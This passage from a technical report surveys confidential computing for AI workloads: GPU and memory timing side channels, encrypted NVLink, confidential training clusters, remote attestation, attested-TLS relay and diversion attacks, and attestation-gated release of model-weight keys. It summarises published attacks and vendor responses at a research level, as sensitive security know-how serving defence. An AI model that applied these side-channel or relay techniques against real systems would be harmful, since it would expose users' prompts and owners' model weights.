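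A precise timer helps an attacker in a similar way, by measuring how much two programs slow each other down when they compete for the same hardware. But Nertney and Mandakolathur list only the counters as disabled and don't mention restricting timers. Two attacks published in autumn 2026 use only timing.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory, and the driver moves busy pages closer to the GPU. Customers who share the GPU through its partitioning feature, MIG, also share these counters and the driver. A spy in one partition could time its own page moves to identify which language model was running in another, with around 90 percent accuracy or better. It could also estimate the number of tokens the model processed, with an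 average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection.

They did not report testing the attack in confidential mode, but its preconditions do not match that mode. The spy and the victim were in containers that shared one GPU and one driver, whereas NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one VM, which runs its own driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur also list only Intel and AMD processors as suitable hosts.

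The November attack is harder to dismiss because the spy and the victim have separate GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a spy that repeatedly reads its own buffer in the server's main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory through the same memory controller, the spy's reads slow down. From the length of the slowdown, the spy can infer how long the victim's model took to answer.

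The spy could tell one request from the next in about two thirds of runs, and in those runs its estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. For some models it could also tell whether the model had refused, because those models give short refusals. The attack worked only when the victim kept part of the model in main memory and wrote to it steadily. A standard production setup, which wrote in short bursts, did not leak.

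Song and colleagues do not report a test in confidential mode either. They found that the signal depends on how many different pages of main memory the victim writes to, and that ordinary transfers through a bounce buffer produced no usable signal. This suggests that confidential mode, which uses encrypted bounce buffers, would block or weaken the attack, though encrypted buffers might behave differently from ordinary ones. Direct access would let the GPU write across the VM's memory again, which could bring the leak back.

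Placing customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminates the signal. In one test, it cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This defends against snooping by other customers, but the host controls the placement, so a customer who distrusts the operator cannot rely on it.

AES-GCM hides the contents of each transfer, but a hostile operator can still see from the host when the GPU writes to the bounce buffer and how much it writes. If the server sends each new token back to the CPU as the model produces it, the operator can estimate the length of an answer by counting the transfers. The count is less informative when the server handles many users at once, because a single transfer can then carry tokens for all of them.

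## Multi-GPU servers, racks and training clusters

A model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each needs 400 GB for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a company has to split the model across at least six of them. The GPUs exchange data constantly while the model runs. Inside one server, they do this over NVLink, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. An attacker who can read those links can get the data without breaking into any GPU.

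### What crosses between GPUs

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the layer's output. The GPUs then add their parts together, an operation called an all-reduce, before the model can continue. The sums are activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, normally with two all-reduces each, and represents a token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, so the all-reduces produce about 2.6 MB of activations per token. The model computes the keys and values in its KV cache from these activations, so anyone who has both the activations and the weights can rebuild the cache and recover the prompt from it.

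Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. Activations move between GPUs only when they pass from one group to the next, so there is less traffic, but the activations sent are just as revealing.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts (sub-networks) of a mixture-of-experts model over several GPUs. Each token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for that token, and the results travel back. Encryption hides the activations, but the amount of data sent to each GPU might still reveal something about which experts the model used.

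Training also produces gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. In data parallelism, groups of GPUs process different examples and average their gradients before each update. A gradient computed from only a few examples can reveal much of their content. An attacker who has an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, could also record the averaged gradients and repeat the updates to obtain the finished weights. Many training systems also send slices of the weights between GPUs at every step.

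### Protected PCIe on Hopper

In Hopper's single-GPU mode, each confidential VM has only one GPU, so the VM cannot run a model split across several. NVIDIA's original multi-GPU design treated NVLink and its switches as untrusted. According to NVIDIA's *PPCIE Introduction*, a copy engine had to encrypt all data before it left a GPU, and another had to decrypt it on arrival, which added delay.

NVIDIA replaced this design with Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches in a server to one confidential VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA says it removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance. The customer now has to trust the switches too, so attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs.

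A hostile hypervisor should gain little from the unencrypted links, because no other VM can use those GPUs or switches. But a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink data. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. That difficulty may not last, because equipment for reading a server's memory bus became much cheaper within a few years. NVLink is much faster, though, and probably harder to tap.

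Protected PCIe also cannot change its encryption keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an application will crash if a key runs out of initialization vectors, and advises customers to restart the VM to get new keys. Each restart would interrupt a long training run and require the server to pass attestation again.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink, so the copy engines no longer have to do this work. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that gives one confidential VM up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited Blackwell to one GPU per VM.

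The software arrived later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that it worked, with encryption, under driver version 590. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran both inference and training on eight B200s in this mode. Their company, Confidential.ai, works in confidential computing, but their tests show that the mode was usable by mid-2026.

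Customers lose some functions in exchange, including NVSwitch multicast, in which a GPU sends data to the switch once and the switch copies it to the other GPUs. Neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell's encrypted mode supports multicast. Encryption may be part of the reason, since a switch could not easily copy a message if each receiving GPU used a different key. But it cannot be the whole reason, because Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink. Programs that rely on multicast need another method. Asad and Grunseid changed one common routine, which combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it, so that it worked without multicast.

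They also found that CUDA's usual timing function gives unreliable results in confidential mode, sometimes returning negative times. Serving software uses these timings to choose the fastest version of a routine, so they switched the software to another clock on the GPU. They attribute the unreliable timings to a defense against timing attacks. That defense can't be very strong if programs can still read the other clock.

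### Protection across a rack

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA presented in January 2026, extends the protected group from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts the traffic on every bus. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the Vera processor's own confidential computing feature makes this possible.

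NVIDIA therefore supplies the CPU's TEE as well as the GPU's. The customer no longer depends on Intel or AMD, but a serious flaw at NVIDIA could expose both TEEs.

| System | Protected group | Link between CPU and GPU | Links between GPUs | What the customer trusts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one VM | Encrypted | Plaintext | Intel or AMD CPU, GPUs, switches and the physical security of NVLink | Shipping |
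| Blackwell multi-GPU mode | Up to 8 GPUs in one VM | Encrypted | Encrypted | Intel or AMD CPU and GPUs; the switches' access to plaintext is unclear | Shipping |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA's CPUs, GPUs and interconnects | Hardware in production; public evidence for the protection comes from NVIDIA |

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and nine other cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. They may not all rent out protected Vera Rubin racks yet.

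新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing now also covers the previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, and that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use them. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run their own software directly on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre. If the developer controls all the software, the cloud company's hypervisor is no longer a threat, but the company still has physical access. Grace Blackwell racks use Grace CPUs instead of the Intel or AMD processors that earlier confidential GPU systems required, so a buyer should ask what protects the CPU's memory.

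### Leaving the server

Even a 72-GPU rack is small for frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 such racks, and gradients would have to travel between them over an ordinary network.

GPUs in different servers normally communicate through remote direct memory access (RDMA). In NVIDIA's version, GPUDirect RDMA, a network card reads data directly from one GPU's memory, and a card in the other server writes it directly into the receiving GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks this because the network card is outside the TEE. NVIDIA lists passing references to GPU memory outside the trusted boundary as inherently incompatible with confidential computing.

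The data therefore has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The driver decrypts it in the confidential VM's private memory.
3. The VM encrypts it again, with a key it shares with the other server, and hands the ciphertext to the network card.
4. The receiving VM decrypts the data, and its driver encrypts it for the receiving GPU.
5. The receiving GPU decrypts it into protected memory.

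Each transfer is encrypted and decrypted three times. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between the CPU and one GPU in confidential mode. The speed is limited because the current software uses only one CPU core to encrypt each GPU's traffic.

This is a particular problem for services that use separate servers for the two stages of answering a prompt. A prefill server processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to a decode server, which generates the answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a prompt of 32,768 tokens is about 10.7 GB at two bytes per number. At 10 GB/s, the cache would take about a second to leave one GPU and another second to enter the next, unless the two steps overlapped. At 800 gigabits per second, the transfer would take about a tenth of a second. A company could avoid the network by keeping both stages within one group of GPUs connected by encrypted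 NVLink.

Faster network encryption would solve part of the problem. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt traffic from Vera Rubin racks at up to 800 gigabits per second. This protects data on the cables, but if a network card that the cloud company controls does the encrypting, that card receives the data unencrypted.

Asad and Grunseid think TDISP, the protocol for admitting devices to a confidential VM, would be a better solution. If the VM could verify and admit both the GPU and the network card, the two could exchange data directly over an encrypted PCIe link. The system they tested did not support this. The cards would also need keys for the network between servers, and the customer would have to trust the cards' firmware.

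The link encryption that TDISP relies on has had flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, warns that they could let an attacker with physical or low-level access make a receiver accept old or corrupted data. Manufacturers have to fix their implementations and distribute new firmware.

### Storage and checkpoints

A training run saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, often about 14 bytes per parameter in total, so each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up around 14 TB. The storage system is outside the TEE, so the VM has to encrypt each checkpoint before writing it.

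As with server memory, an authentication tag reveals any change to a checkpoint but does not stop a hostile storage operator from returning an older one. A VM that has just restarted has no record of its own showing which checkpoint is the latest. The lab therefore has to record the latest checkpoint's hash or number somewhere the operator cannot alter, and check the returned checkpoint against that record before training resumes.

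### A training run on many servers

One hostile server can defeat the protection of a whole cluster. If every server holds a full copy of the model, any of them could leak all the weights or corrupt the training by sending false gradients. The lab therefore has to check each server before admitting it to the cluster.

NVIDIA already offers software that does this for individual servers. Its Confidential Containers run programs inside confidential VMs under Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters. NVIDIA describes the use of a key broker, a service that releases the model's decryption key into protected memory only if the machine's attestation report satisfies a policy. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the first general release supports Protected PCIe. A lab could extend the procedure to a training cluster as follows:

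1. The lab sets a policy that lists the software measurements and firmware versions it accepts.
2. Each server starts a confidential VM, which creates its own key pair. The VM collects attestation reports from the CPU, the GPUs and, where necessary, the switches. The CPU's report includes the VM's public key.
3. A verifier checks the reports against the policy and establishes that they all come from the same server. The TEE.fail researchers got past weaker checks with a GPU report from another computer.
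4. The key broker encrypts the keys for the training data and checkpoints so that only this VM can open them. It also signs a certificate that makes the VM a member of the run.
5. Servers that need to exchange gradients check each other's certificates and agree on a separate key for each connection.

If the whole cluster shared one network key, a single compromised server could expose all the traffic. A separate key for each pair of servers would require 499,500 keys in a cluster of 1,000, but a server usually exchanges gradients with only some of the others and needs keys only for those connections.

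When a server fails, the others cannot complete the next all-reduce, and training stops. The program that coordinates the run, which must be outside the operator's control, revokes the failed server's certificate. The remaining servers agree on new network keys, in case the failed server is still running and listening. A spare server then goes through steps 2 to 5. Once it has joined, all the servers load the latest checkpoint and continue. The lab can shorten the interruption by attesting spares in advance.

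A hostile operator can also exploit replacement by switching off a server, since denial of service is out of scope, and offering a tampered one in its place. An interposer on the new server's memory bus would not necessarily show up in its attestation report. The lab could accept only processors it registered before the run, but the operator could still tamper with a registered server during a supposed repair. Real failures are frequent in a large cluster, so a few deliberate ones might not stand out.

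### Whether frontier labs train this way

As of early December 2026, no frontier-scale training run is publicly known to have used confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid trained models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters on a single server, where confidential mode slowed training by roughly 10 to 13 percent in the best configurations. Their work shows that confidential training on eight GPUs is practical, but they did not test traffic between servers.

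Large AI companies' known uses of confidential computing mostly involve running or adapting finished models. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced that its confidential computing could protect prompts and fine-tuning data for Google's Gemini models. In the same announcement, NVIDIA said that OpenAI was running ChatGPT on Grace Blackwell racks at Google Cloud and that Thinking Machines Lab was using them for training, but it did not link either project to confidential mode.

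A lab might keep such a run secret, but labs also have reasons not to attempt one. A lab that trains in its own data centre has no outside operator to exclude, and one that rents a cluster would have to give up direct transfers between GPUs in different servers. Confidential Bare Metal is aimed at labs that rent, and it could make them more willing to try if it also allows those transfers.

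## Remote attestation: how a machine proves what it runs

Customers cannot inspect a distant server in person before sending it data. Remote attestation lets them use a signed message to decide whether to trust it. A mistake in that decision can undo the protection of an enclave, a confidential VM or a GPU.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines the roles in remote attestation in RFC 9334. The attester is the machine being checked, such as a confidential VM, and it produces the attestation report. The verifier checks the report. The relying party acts on the result, for example by uploading patient records or closing the connection. The endorser, usually the chip maker, issues certificates showing that the attester's signing key belongs to genuine hardware. The verifier also needs the expected measurements, which the chip maker can supply for firmware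 and the customer can supply for its own software.

An attestation report can reach a verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the attester sends the report to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and receives a result. In the passport model, the attester sends the report to the verifier itself and receives a signed result, which it can show to many relying parties.

### One exchange, from challenge to decision

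Cocos AI is a platform on which several organisations can compute on their combined private data. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how a customer's program checked a confidential VM in early 2026. The program was both relying party and verifier. On an AMD server, the exchange went as follows:

1. As the VM starts, AMD's security co-processor hashes its initial contents. Later stages of the boot add their own measurements to the registers of a TPM.
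2. The customer's program picks 64 random bytes, called a nonce, and sends them to the VM as a challenge. A report recorded earlier cannot contain the new nonce, so an attacker cannot replay one.
3. The VM creates a key pair for this connection only. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the co-processor for a report that includes the hash. The co-processor signs the hash along with the measurement.
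4. The program checks the report's signature against the chip's certificate. It then follows the chain of certificates up to AMD's root certificate.
5. The program recomputes the hash from step 3 and compares it with the one in the report. It also compares the measurements, firmware versions and VM settings with a policy file that the customer controls.
6. If everything matches, the connection opens and the customer can send data. Otherwise the program refuses the connection.

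The program used this procedure instead of the usual TLS certificate check because the VM could sign its own certificate. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the procedure would have left the connection entirely unverified.

The boot measurements in step 1 need a rule for combining many hashes in a few registers. A TPM register never takes a new value directly. Software can only extend it:

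new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. This makes the register's value hard to forge, but it also makes the expected value hard to maintain. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that one register can cover the firmware version, processor patches and boot settings together, so any update produces a completely different value. A company running four firmware versions, three bootloaders and five kernels could have 60 legitimate combinations. A verifier that lacks the expected value for one of them will reject a legitimate machine, and an administrator under pressure may then loosen the policy.

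### What the reports contain

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured software | The VM's initial contents | The VM's initial contents, plus four registers that the VM's software can extend | 64 records for GPU firmware and configuration |
| Platform | Firmware versions and settings such as hyperthreading | TDX module's measurement and security versions | Driver and firmware identifiers |
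| VM settings | Policy, including whether debugging is allowed | Attributes, including whether debugging is on | None |
| Data from the requester | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | The verifier's nonce |
| Signing key | Usually derived from secrets in the chip and its firmware version | Held by Intel's Quoting Enclave | Derived from a secret in the GPU and its firmware measurements |

The difference in measured software affects how a customer builds an image. A TDX VM can record later boot stages in the hardware's own registers. An AMD report has only the launch measurement, so the initial code has to check whatever it loads next, or the customer needs a virtual TPM to record it. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's report now also shows whether the firmware completed its start-up check for duplicate memory addresses, which defends against the BadRAM attack.

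Neither CPU design assigns a meaning to the requester's 64 bytes. The hardware signs whatever the VM supplies, so the verifier has to use the measurement to check that the VM runs software that fills the field correctly.

NVIDIA's procedure has more steps because the customer does not choose the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier in the confidential VM checks a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, since a tampered driver could supply a false one, and uses an NVIDIA service to check the chain for revoked certificates. It then reads the reported driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable hashes for those versions, and compares them with the report's records. If all the checks succeed, the user can mark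 the GPU as ready for work.

The GPU's report does not cover the customer's model or the program that serves it, so the confidential VM's measurements have to cover both.

### Linking the GPU to the VM

A relying party can't conclude from a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report that an AI server is protected, because the reports could describe two different machines. An operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU and collect the GPU report from a genuine H100 elsewhere. The nonce shows only that the GPU report is recent, and the report doesn't identify the VM that uses the GPU.

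The VM's own software has to provide the link. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts. Here the VM is the lead attester:

1. The driver in the VM opens an encrypted SPDM session with the GPU. The GPU signs the key exchange with a key from its certificate chain, so an intermediary cannot take over the session.
2. The verifier in the VM checks the GPU's report, and the VM sends the GPU no data until the check succeeds.
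3. The VM puts a hash of the GPU's report in the 64-byte field of its own report, along with the nonce and its public key.
4. The relying party checks both reports. The VM's measurements have to cover the driver and the verifier, which shows that the VM would have rejected a false GPU.

"Attached" then means that the GPU is the other endpoint of the VM's encrypted session. A hostile host could forward the PCIe traffic to a genuine GPU in another server, but the prompt would stay encrypted until it reached that GPU's protected memory.

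This method depends entirely on the CPU report. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can forge one. There may then be no honest VM to check the GPU, and the attacker can add a GPU report from another computer. Putting the VM's public key in the GPU's nonce would not prevent this, because the attacker could request a report with that nonce from the other computer's GPU.

### Checking locally or through a service

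A relying party can run the verifier itself, as Cocos AI's customers do, so that it sets its own policy and does not have to trust anyone else's verdict. But it still needs certificates, revocation lists and reference values from the chip maker, and someone has to keep the policy up to date.

Chip makers and cloud companies offer verifier services, which take an attestation report and return a signed result that an ordinary program can check. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* used Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service in a test of Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. When different companies check the CPU and the GPU, the customer still has to make sure that both results are for the same system.

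Using the chip maker's service requires little additional trust, because the chip maker could already forge reports with its own keys. However, it adds another signing key that an attacker could steal and another service that could fail. A service run by the cloud company is a weaker choice for anyone who wants protection from that company, because the company could approve a machine it has tampered with.

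The same problem can arise even when the customer runs the verifier. Microsoft's Azure gives confidential VMs a virtual TPM, whose registers record how the VM started. In a presentation to the IETF, Sardar (2025) asked who owns the secret from which this TPM derives its main key and who signs that key. If Microsoft controls either the secret or the signing, the customer is relying on Microsoft for part of the evidence.

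Signed results also go out of date. A relying party that accepts a result for 24 hours will keep trusting a machine for up to a day after someone discovers a flaw in it.

### Why a report must belong to the connection

A genuine report is not secret, so an attacker can obtain one and present it as their own. Suppose a user connects to a server that the attacker controls. The attacker forwards the user's nonce to a real confidential VM and returns the VM's report. Every signature and measurement is correct, but the user's prompt goes to the attacker. Including the VM's public key in the report is meant to prevent this, because the attacker lacks the matching private key.

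The details of attestation are easy to get wrong. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, software that runs clusters of confidential VMs. Constellation tied the connection's key to a machine's TPM but not to the measurements in the TPM's registers, so an insider at the cloud company could have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster.

Attested TLS adds the attestation report to the handshake, which sets up an ordinary TLS connection. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client and server exchange public values from which both compute a shared secret. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far. Both sides then derive the keys that protect the application's data. Most designs send the report in or alongside the server's certificate, before the two sides have those keys.

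### The attacks from TU Dresden

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden published two kinds of attack on these designs. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks that don't require breaking the cryptography.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and a design proposed at the IETF. Both designs replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns that some genuine TEE is running the right software, but it no longer checks which server it has reached. An attacker on the network can divert the client to another machine running the same software.

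If a user is diverted to another machine and that machine is sound, the user's data remains protected. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine open to physical attack. But an attacker can buy such a machine, install an interposer on it at home and divert customers to it from a well-guarded data centre.

The other result concerns relay attacks, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while exchanging data with another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes tests of seven ways to bind a report to a connection, none of which prevented the relay attack. Four put a single value in the report: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or a value that TLS derives early in the handshake. The other three combine some of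 these values.

An attacker who has stolen the private key that the VM created for the connection can forward the client's nonce to the VM, receive a genuine report and use the key to complete the handshake. The attacker then has a shared secret with the client and can read everything the client sends. The report matches the public key, but it doesn't depend on the keys that encrypt the application's data.

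The researchers distinguish three levels of binding: to the shared secret, to the keys that protect the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that protect the application's data. According to an earlier version of their draft on the IETF website, the early TLS value achieves the weakest level. Their proposal, which changes the message containing the server's signature, achieves the middle one. They think the strongest may be impossible during the handshake. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes this to the server sending the report before the final keys exist.

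### How serious the relay attack is

Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records the flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel, and lists its severity as 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare that score with the 5.9 for Fabricked, the attack on AMD's memory routing, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

That comparison is misleading because an attack such as Fabricked could be the first step of a relay attack. A relay attacker needs the VM's private key, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks as ways to get it.

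Sardar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also obtain the key by guessing it. The VM's software generates the key from random numbers, and on some AMD Zen 5 processors an instruction that produces such numbers could return poor ones while signalling success. A valid attestation report would not reveal this. The researchers acknowledge that the flaw does not show that any particular attested TLS product is vulnerable.

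Combining the two attacks is more dangerous. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes this combination in Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems. Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected measurements and patch levels, whichever machine produced it. An attacker who had broken one TEE machine anywhere and could intercept the network traffic could therefore impersonate the customer's service. Guards at the customer's data centre would not prevent this, because the attacker never has to go there.

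### Replies from vendors and the IETF

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Its developers acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and published further advisories in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | The company published an advisory on 29 July; a later entry lists versions before 1.16.0 as vulnerable |
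| Privasys | The company published advisories on 3 September and moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake a day later |
| Meta's Private Processing | Meta revised its specification, but the researchers still consider it vulnerable |

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted that their design depended on one key staying secret. They planned to adopt the binding the researchers proposed and to investigate attestation after the handshake. They also argued that the design still gave meaningful protection because an attacker must break the TEE's memory isolation as well as intercept the network. One of the August advisories described a simpler mistake, in which Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing.

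Sardar and colleagues' September draft also lists Contrast as still vulnerable. OffSeq's entry for Contrast, dated a few weeks later on 27 September, suggests that version 1.16.0 fixes the problem. The researchers' dated list of vendor acknowledgements does not include Meta. The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system and not found the relay attack, but it did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

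The researchers recommend attestation after the handshake, once the client and server have finished setting up the connection. The VM then requests a report containing a value derived from that connection's keys. An attacker who stole only the VM's TLS key could not get the VM to produce a report for the attacker's own connection. The client must hold back its data until it has checked the report, which adds a delay.

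Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential computing software, recommends attesting each machine first and then giving it a shared secret for setting up connections. He says this makes diversion impossible. But the connection that delivers the secret needs the same binding. A compromised machine that runs the right software and passes attestation would also receive the secret.

The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardize attested TLS. The group's charter, in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for researchers to formally analyse the protocol while the group is writing it, and forbids changes to existing TLS messages. That restriction appears to rule out the researchers' fix for attestation during the handshake. The November 2025 minutes in IETF's *SEAT* record an area director saying that the group had not excluded any approach.

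At a meeting in March 2026, Usama and Tiru (2026) asked the group to adopt a design for attestation after the handshake. The proponents of an older design for attestation during the handshake withdrew it on 23 July. That month, *SEAT Architecture*, by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, proposed that any solution should use a binding value specific to the session. The group has adopted a draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), but has not finished a protocol. A company deploying attested TLS in late 2026 therefore has to choose a binding method without a standard.

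### Which standards cover which part

| Standard or project | Organisation | Function |
|---|---|---|
| RATS | IETF | Defines the roles and how reports and results travel between them |
| SEAT | IETF | Will bind reports to TLS connections |
| DICE | Trusted Computing Group | Derives a device's keys from a built-in secret and its firmware |
| SPDM | DMTF | Lets a device prove its identity, report measurements and agree on session keys |
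| TDISP | PCI-SIG, the group behind PCIe | Governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM |
| Open-source projects | Confidential Computing Consortium | Provide working code, such as Veraison for building verifiers and Gramine for running programs in enclaves |

DICE connects a signature to the firmware that was running when the device made it. The device combines its built-in secret with a hash of the first firmware it loads, and derives its keys from the result. If an attacker changes one bit of that firmware, the device derives different keys, so its old certificate no longer matches. NVIDIA's GPUs derive their attestation key in a similar way. AMD's processors derive theirs using the firmware's version number, so a processor running old firmware cannot sign as if it had the latest patch.

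### What a valid report cannot show

An attestation report does not show where a machine is. AMD's reports can identify the individual chip, and every NVIDIA GPU has its own identity certificate, so a verifier can restrict access to a list of known devices. But somebody has to compile that list, and IETF participants have asked how a relying party would get the correct identifiers. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it owns.

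A report also does not show that the measured code is safe. The launch measurement stays the same for as long as the VM runs, even if an attacker later breaks into it over the network. Sardar and colleagues argue that most applications need repeated attestation, but this detects a break-in only if the new report covers something the break-in changed.

Finally, a verifier cannot tell a signature made with a stolen key from a genuine one. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, which lets them forge reports for those chips. A verifier can check a revocation list, but a stolen key appears there only after someone discovers the theft. The DDRop attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues did not require a stolen key.

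## Releasing keys for encrypted weights and data

A company that has spent millions of dollars training a speech model may want to license it to a bank, which will run it on rented GPUs. If the company sends the weights unencrypted, the bank's staff or the cloud provider can copy them. Instead, it can encrypt the weights and have a key broker release the key only after attestation. Companies already use confidential computing hardware to protect licensed models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* cites the voice AI company Deepgram, which works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on the premises of regulated customers.

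### From the owner's disk to the GPU

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for the open-source Confidential Containers software. Simplified, it goes as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and uploads the file to ordinary storage. A thief who copies the file cannot use it.
2. The owner gives the key to the broker, with a policy that says which machines may receive it.
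3. The cloud provider starts a confidential VM and attaches a GPU in confidential mode.
4. Software in the VM creates a key pair, asks the broker for the model key, and answers the broker's nonce with CPU and GPU reports tied to the public key.
5. A verifier checks the reports, and the broker applies the policy to the result.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only that VM can open it.
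7. The VM decrypts the weights in private memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

A broker that holds many owners' keys is an attractive target. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system from Confidential.ai whose broker does not need to see the key. The model owner stores the key in a separate service. The broker forwards the VM's request to that service, which checks the attestation report itself and encrypts the key for the VM. Many existing key-management systems cannot encrypt a key for an outside machine, so the C8s broker can also fetch the unencrypted key and pass it on. An attacker inside the broker at that moment could read the key.

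### A sample policy

In plain words, the speech company's policy might contain these rules:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The CPU report has a valid signature and the broker's nonce | Ordinary software posing as a TEE, or a replayed report |
| The firmware is at least the minimum version | Use of a machine with a known flaw |
| Debugging is off | The hypervisor asking the hardware for the VM's memory in plaintext |
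| The VM's measurement is on the approved list | A modified kernel that copies the weights |
| The GPU is in confidential mode with approved firmware | The VM sending the weights to a GPU whose memory the host can read |
| The program and its start-up options match the approved ones | The bank running a program that saves the decrypted weights to disk |
| Nobody can open a shell in the VM or copy files into it | An administrator taking the weights from inside |
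| This program may receive this particular key | Another customer's approved program fetching the speech model |
| Refuse all other requests | A gap in the rules releasing the key |

Trustee, the key broker that Confidential Containers uses, divides this work among three services. One stores the expected measurements, a second compares reports with them, and a third applies the policy and hands out keys.

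Trustee's default policy is far weaker than the one in the table. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, it accepts a request from any real TEE, regardless of its firmware and software. The bank could therefore run its own program in a genuine confidential VM and receive the key. The documentation recommends releasing secrets only when the comparison is rated "affirming", but its examples check that rating only for the CPU. This is enough if the measured software in the VM will not use an unprotected GPU. Otherwise the policy needs a separate GPU rule, as in the configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*.

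### Containers and the untrusted control plane

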